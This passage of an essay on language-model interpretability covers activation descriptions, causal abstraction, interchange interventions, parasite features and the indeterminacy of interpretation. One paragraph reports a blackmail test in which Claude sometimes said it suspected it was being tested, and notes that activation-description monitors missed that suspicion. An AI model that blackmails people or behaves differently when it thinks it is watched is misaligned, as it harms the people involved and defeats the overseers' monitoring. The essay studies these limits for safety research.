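Bazzani and Mossing also tracked scores on several tasks over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. In one task, someone reads only the descriptions and tries to work out when a piece of prose was written. Another tests whether a description reveals a secret word that the model has learned to withhold. A third tests whether a description mentions a plausible method for a maths problem that the model answered without showing its working. Scores on every task rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the secret-word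 score kept improving for most of training, but the scores for maths and historical period fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that text which helps the reconstructor may gradually replace text which helps a human investigator.

Another of their tests is closer to what Šekrst and Geld ask for, because it concerns what caused the model's answer. The researchers give Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, they ask it again without the mark to find out whether the mark caused the error. A judge then reads a description of the activation at the last mark and estimates whether that mark caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped.

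One explanation is that the activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the mark. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related study by Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether several interpretability tools, including NLAs, help predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. The tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone. A description can therefore reveal a secret word but do little to explain why the model acted as it did.

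Anthropic nevertheless relies increasingly on tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that turn activations into text already help monitor models in use, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools can miss even what a model has written out. In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes stated that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of activations right next to those statements didn't mention the suspicion.

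## Can the evidence ever single out one interpretation?

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating the language of a previously uncontacted people. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains that "undetached rabbit part" and "temporal stage of a rabbit" fit the evidence just as well. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. Quine concluded that translation is *indeterminate*, meaning that several translations can fit everything the speaker does.

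*Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that learners can cope with infinitely many possible meanings if they find some more plausible than others. The main difficulty, and the one that concerned Quine more, is that different meanings can apply in exactly the same situations. A learner who finds "rabbit" more plausible will settle on it, but that preference comes from the learner, not from the evidence.

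*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who interpret neural networks to Quine's linguist. The engineers have one large advantage over the linguist because they can change a network's internal state and run it again.

### Mappings that are free to do anything

Suppose every sentence containing "bank" produces a slightly different activation. If a researcher may use any mapping from activations to meanings, they can write a list that assigns "river" or "money" to each activation, and it will fit perfectly. A list that assigns each activation to a left-handed or right-handed writer will fit perfectly too.

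Philosophers met this problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces this problem to Hilary Putnam and John Searle. If an object runs a program whenever someone can pair its successive states with the program's steps, then almost anything that passes through enough states runs almost any program. The usual reply is that the pairing must also hold for what would have happened had a state been different. Researchers can test this directly in a neural network.

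### One interchange intervention

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task from animal psychology, in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, because the objects within each pair match. It is also "yes" for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because the objects within each pair differ.

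A simple model of the task has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches and B₂ whether the second does, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. A researcher can test whether a network works this way as follows:

1. Choose a *base* input in which both pairs match and a *source* input in which neither does. The correct answer to each is "yes".
2. In the simple model, replace the base input's B₁ with the source input's. The first pair now counts as different and the second as matching, so the answer becomes "no".
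3. Run the network on both inputs, and copy the activations that supposedly encode B₁ from the source run into the base run.
4. Check whether the network also answers "no".

This is an *interchange intervention*. It is the same operation as activation patching, except that the simple model predicts the result in advance. Neither input produces a "no" by itself, so the network can't match the prediction by copying the source's answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the simple model's.

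In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, it is easy to find B₁. Two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero only when the first two inputs match, so the researcher copies those two neurons. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an invertible *alignment map* φ, which describes an activation in new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert back:

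h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

A method called *distributed alignment search* learns φ by training it to make the network's outputs match the simple model's predictions. For a network trained on the pairs task, using a rotation as φ was enough to make them match.

### The researcher writes the specification

A researcher has to write down the simple model before using the method. For "bank", they might propose one variable with the values "river" and "money", a rule for how earlier words set it, and a rule for how it affects the next word. Someone else might add a third value for the bank's building, or a separate variable for the topic. Interchange interventions can score these proposals but not generate them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that there is no systematic way to choose which candidates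 to test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a theoretical paper on which changes of representation preserve a causal abstraction, also takes the simple model as given.

Some benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using variables with known values. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well methods isolate one attribute of an entity in the activations of Llama 2 7B. The entities include 3,552 cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a method proposes a feature for a city's continent. The researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and give the feature the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same change while the model runs on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

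A method's score averages how often the swap changes the target attribute correctly and how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged.

| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

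A swap that did nothing would score 50%, since it would change neither the target nor anything else. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly lower, and even the best method was far from perfect.

RAVEL can therefore show which methods are better at finding a variable whose values everyone accepts, including for cities the method hasn't seen. Failures are harder to interpret. No method could separate a city's country from its language, and the cause could be the methods or the way Llama stores the facts. It is also debatable whether a feature that changes both attributes should count as a failure, as it does in RAVEL, because if Paris were in Japan, people there might well speak Japanese. For irony or the sense of "bank", researchers would first have to agree on a list of attributes and on which ones should change together.

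The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes two-digit addition, with a variable for whether to carry a one. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and 18 + 11, which doesn't. Putting the second sum's carry value into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Arithmetic determines the carry for every sum, but not whether a network computes a carry at all. A benchmark can therefore specify the correct value of every variable in a task without establishing whether a network computes those variables.

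### Any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that causal abstraction places almost no limit on interpretations if the alignment map can take any form. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that performs it. The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, each input produces a different activation in every layer, every answer is reachable from every layer, the network is big enough to fit the algorithm, and the network performs the task correctly.

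The result holds because each input has its own activation, so an unrestricted map can identify the input and compute the value of every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can also compute the answer that the algorithm predicts. Some activation makes the network produce that answer, so the map converts back to that activation. The map therefore does the computation, and the network only reads out the result.

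The experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed variable was the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly at every step, including before training.

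These maps are extremely flexible, but Méloux and colleagues show that the problem remains with simpler ones. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to search its parts exhaustively.

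The network contained 85 different parts that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each passed every interchange intervention. It found such places for both algorithms, 159 altogether.

When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. Language models use the same activations for a great many tasks, so they may allow fewer rival explanations than a network that only computes XOR, but nobody can enumerate the explanations to check.

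Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might compute XOR twice, in which case both would be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination*, because each pathway is enough to produce the behaviour. Different interpretations of the same neurons are more worrying, and the average of 536 counts only those.

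### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't look up each input separately. This helps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Geiger and colleagues add that information a linear map can find is probably easy for later layers to read.

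But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, so a test that relies on it can't also establish that they do. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are known to store some variables non-linearly. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained language model. The choice of labels also affects whether storage looks linear. In the Othello work, the representation of the board looked non-linear until researchers labelled discs by player instead of colour.

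Linear maps can also produce false positives. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, (g, n). The first is −1 after "man" and 1 after "woman", and the model ignores it when choosing a verb. The second determines the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". After both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", n is −1. A researcher now proposes, absurdly, that the model uses plural verbs for women, and tests this with the linear map

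φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

The man's activation becomes (−1, 0) and the woman's (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which converts back to (1, 1). Now n is positive and the model writes "are", as the absurd hypothesis predicts. The opposite swap gives (−1, −3) after converting back, and the model writes "is", which the hypothesis also predicts.

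*Parasite Features* calls this a *parasite feature*. The map joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. The paper found one for the same hypothesis in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. It also proves that rotations alone can find parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

The hypothesis about women and plural verbs is easy to reject, because Pythia writes "is" after "woman" without intervention. The carry in addition is more troubling, because it is a sensible hypothesis and Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of the sums right. The researchers couldn't find the carry in that model using rotations, but with the slightly more flexible map they found a feature that changed the tens digit as predicted. Removing the two directions involved lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%,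 while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The model may have compensated for the loss, but it didn't need those directions to add.

### Demanding generalisation

Another reply is that a correct interpretation should keep working in new contexts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Its accuracy was low, so testing on new contexts can identify maps that have only memorised their training examples.

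Geiger and colleagues connect generalisation to the purpose of an explanation. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing B₁ with B₂, the child should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down. They cite later work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

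Parasite features can meet this requirement, since the map for the carry also worked on sums it hadn't been trained on. For language, someone must also decide what counts as a new case of the same thing. Suppose a proposed feature for the river sense of "bank" is inactive at "a bank of snow". Either the feature has failed to generalise or snow was never part of that sense. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* recalls Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that applying a rule requires interpreting it, and that an interpretation can only consist of more rules. A generalisation test requires someone to decide how to classify the new cases, and that decision is part of the specification that language lacks.

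### Preferring interpretations that predict new interventions

The third reply is to prefer the interpretation that best predicts the results of experiments nobody used to find it. *Parasite Features* used this test to reject the claim that Llama needed the carry feature to add. If the claim were true, removing the feature should have caused many wrong answers, but it didn't.

Researchers can use new interventions to decide between any two interpretations that predict different results. For example, if they patch an activation from "bank" into a neutral sentence and the model writes about trees or hills instead of water, that favours "outdoors" over "river". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such targeted interventions for overdetermined networks in particular, but restricting the allowed explanations works better when the data fit too many of them.

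This reply removes more of the problem than the others. It leaves only interpretations that predict the same result in every possible experiment, like "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". For most practical purposes the choice between them doesn't matter, because an engineer who chose the wrong one would never make a wrong prediction. The more serious difficulty is that researchers run only a limited number of experiments, so two interpretations of "bank" may agree on every sentence tried so far and differ on the next one.

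Geiger and colleagues accept that, with an unrestricted map, a network does implement every algorithm that fits, but they deny that each algorithm explains its behaviour well. They think the choice of which maps to allow depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues likewise consider giving up on a unique explanation and asking only for prediction and control. They point out that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

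### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even if we found the right concept, we would still not know what a model is doing with it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes interpreting a model's concepts from interpreting its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

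Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term aim, in which a system records a model's most relevant attitudes over time. To avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, he includes generalised attitudes that even a thermostat could have, such as representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming for 70.

A thought log for "I went to the bank" would have to record more than a river feature, because the model might take the writer to mean a riverbank, might be considering that reading before rejecting it, or might be aiming to joke about it. Chalmers links thought logging to David Lewis's problem of *radical interpretation*, which is to work out what a person believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about them. Earlier versions of the problem, including Quine's, used only behaviour as evidence. Access to a network's activations therefore gives researchers the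 kind of evidence that Lewis wanted.

The extra evidence also adds unknowns. A model that continues the sentence with "fish" may have the belief that the writer means a river and the goal of being helpful, or the belief that the writer means a lender and the goal of being funny. Swapping the word sense once can't distinguish these two explanations, because changing the goal might change the text in the same way. Researchers would have to vary the belief and the goal independently, which requires finding both first.

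### Studying a state without translating it

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) proposes separating the task of locating a representation from the task of translating it into words. Researchers could establish when an internal state occurs, its geometry, and how changing it affects the output, and refer to it by its coordinates instead of a word like "river". A *xeno-representation* is the paper's term for a distinction that a model uses but that no human concept adequately expresses.

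Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but the possible properties of a continuous space of activations can't, so some properties have no finite description. This is true of an idealised space. Real computers store activations with finite precision, so every property has a finite description in principle, though it may be far too long for anyone to understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove trained models use any of the indescribable properties, and they treat whether models do as an empirical question.

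Under their proposal, researchers don't have to choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", or force a human label onto a state that doesn't fit one. But they still have to decide which part of an activation to study. Several places in the XOR network passed the same tests before anyone described them in English, and a parasite feature also has coordinates and reliable effects. Someone who wants to know whether a model understood a hint will also eventually need a translation into English.

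### Declaring the standard in advance

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, keep the translation but make the auditor responsible for it. Before testing whether a system's symbols have the right meanings, the auditor has to declare a space of possible meanings, a measure of distance between them, the intended meaning of each item, and how much error is acceptable. If g(σ) is the meaning that the audit reads from the system for item σ, and I(σ) is the intended one, the error is

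ε(σ) = d(g(σ), I(σ))

where d is the declared distance.

If readers split 60 to 40 between "river" and "money" and a probe assigns probability 1 to "river", the probe's error is 0 when the declared target is the majority label. It is 0.4 when the target is the full split and error is measured as the largest difference in probability. The model's activations are the same in both audits, and the declared targets show why the errors differ.

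The framework also separates the system from the auditor's equipment, which includes any probe that researchers train for the audit. The audit also checks how the system combines symbols. In a toy example, an agent moving around a grid interpreted each symbol accurately but failed on a combination that the auditors had held back. Combining its own interpretations by the declared rule would have given the right result, so the auditors traced the failure to how the agent combined the symbols.

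Declaring the target beforehand stops researchers from adjusting an interpretation to suit the results, but it doesn't make the target correct. Quigley and Maynard acknowledge that agreement may show only that the system conforms to the meanings the analyst assigned. Declaring the target also lets critics know exactly what to challenge. They can repeat the audit with three senses of "bank" instead of two and see whether the claim about the model still holds.
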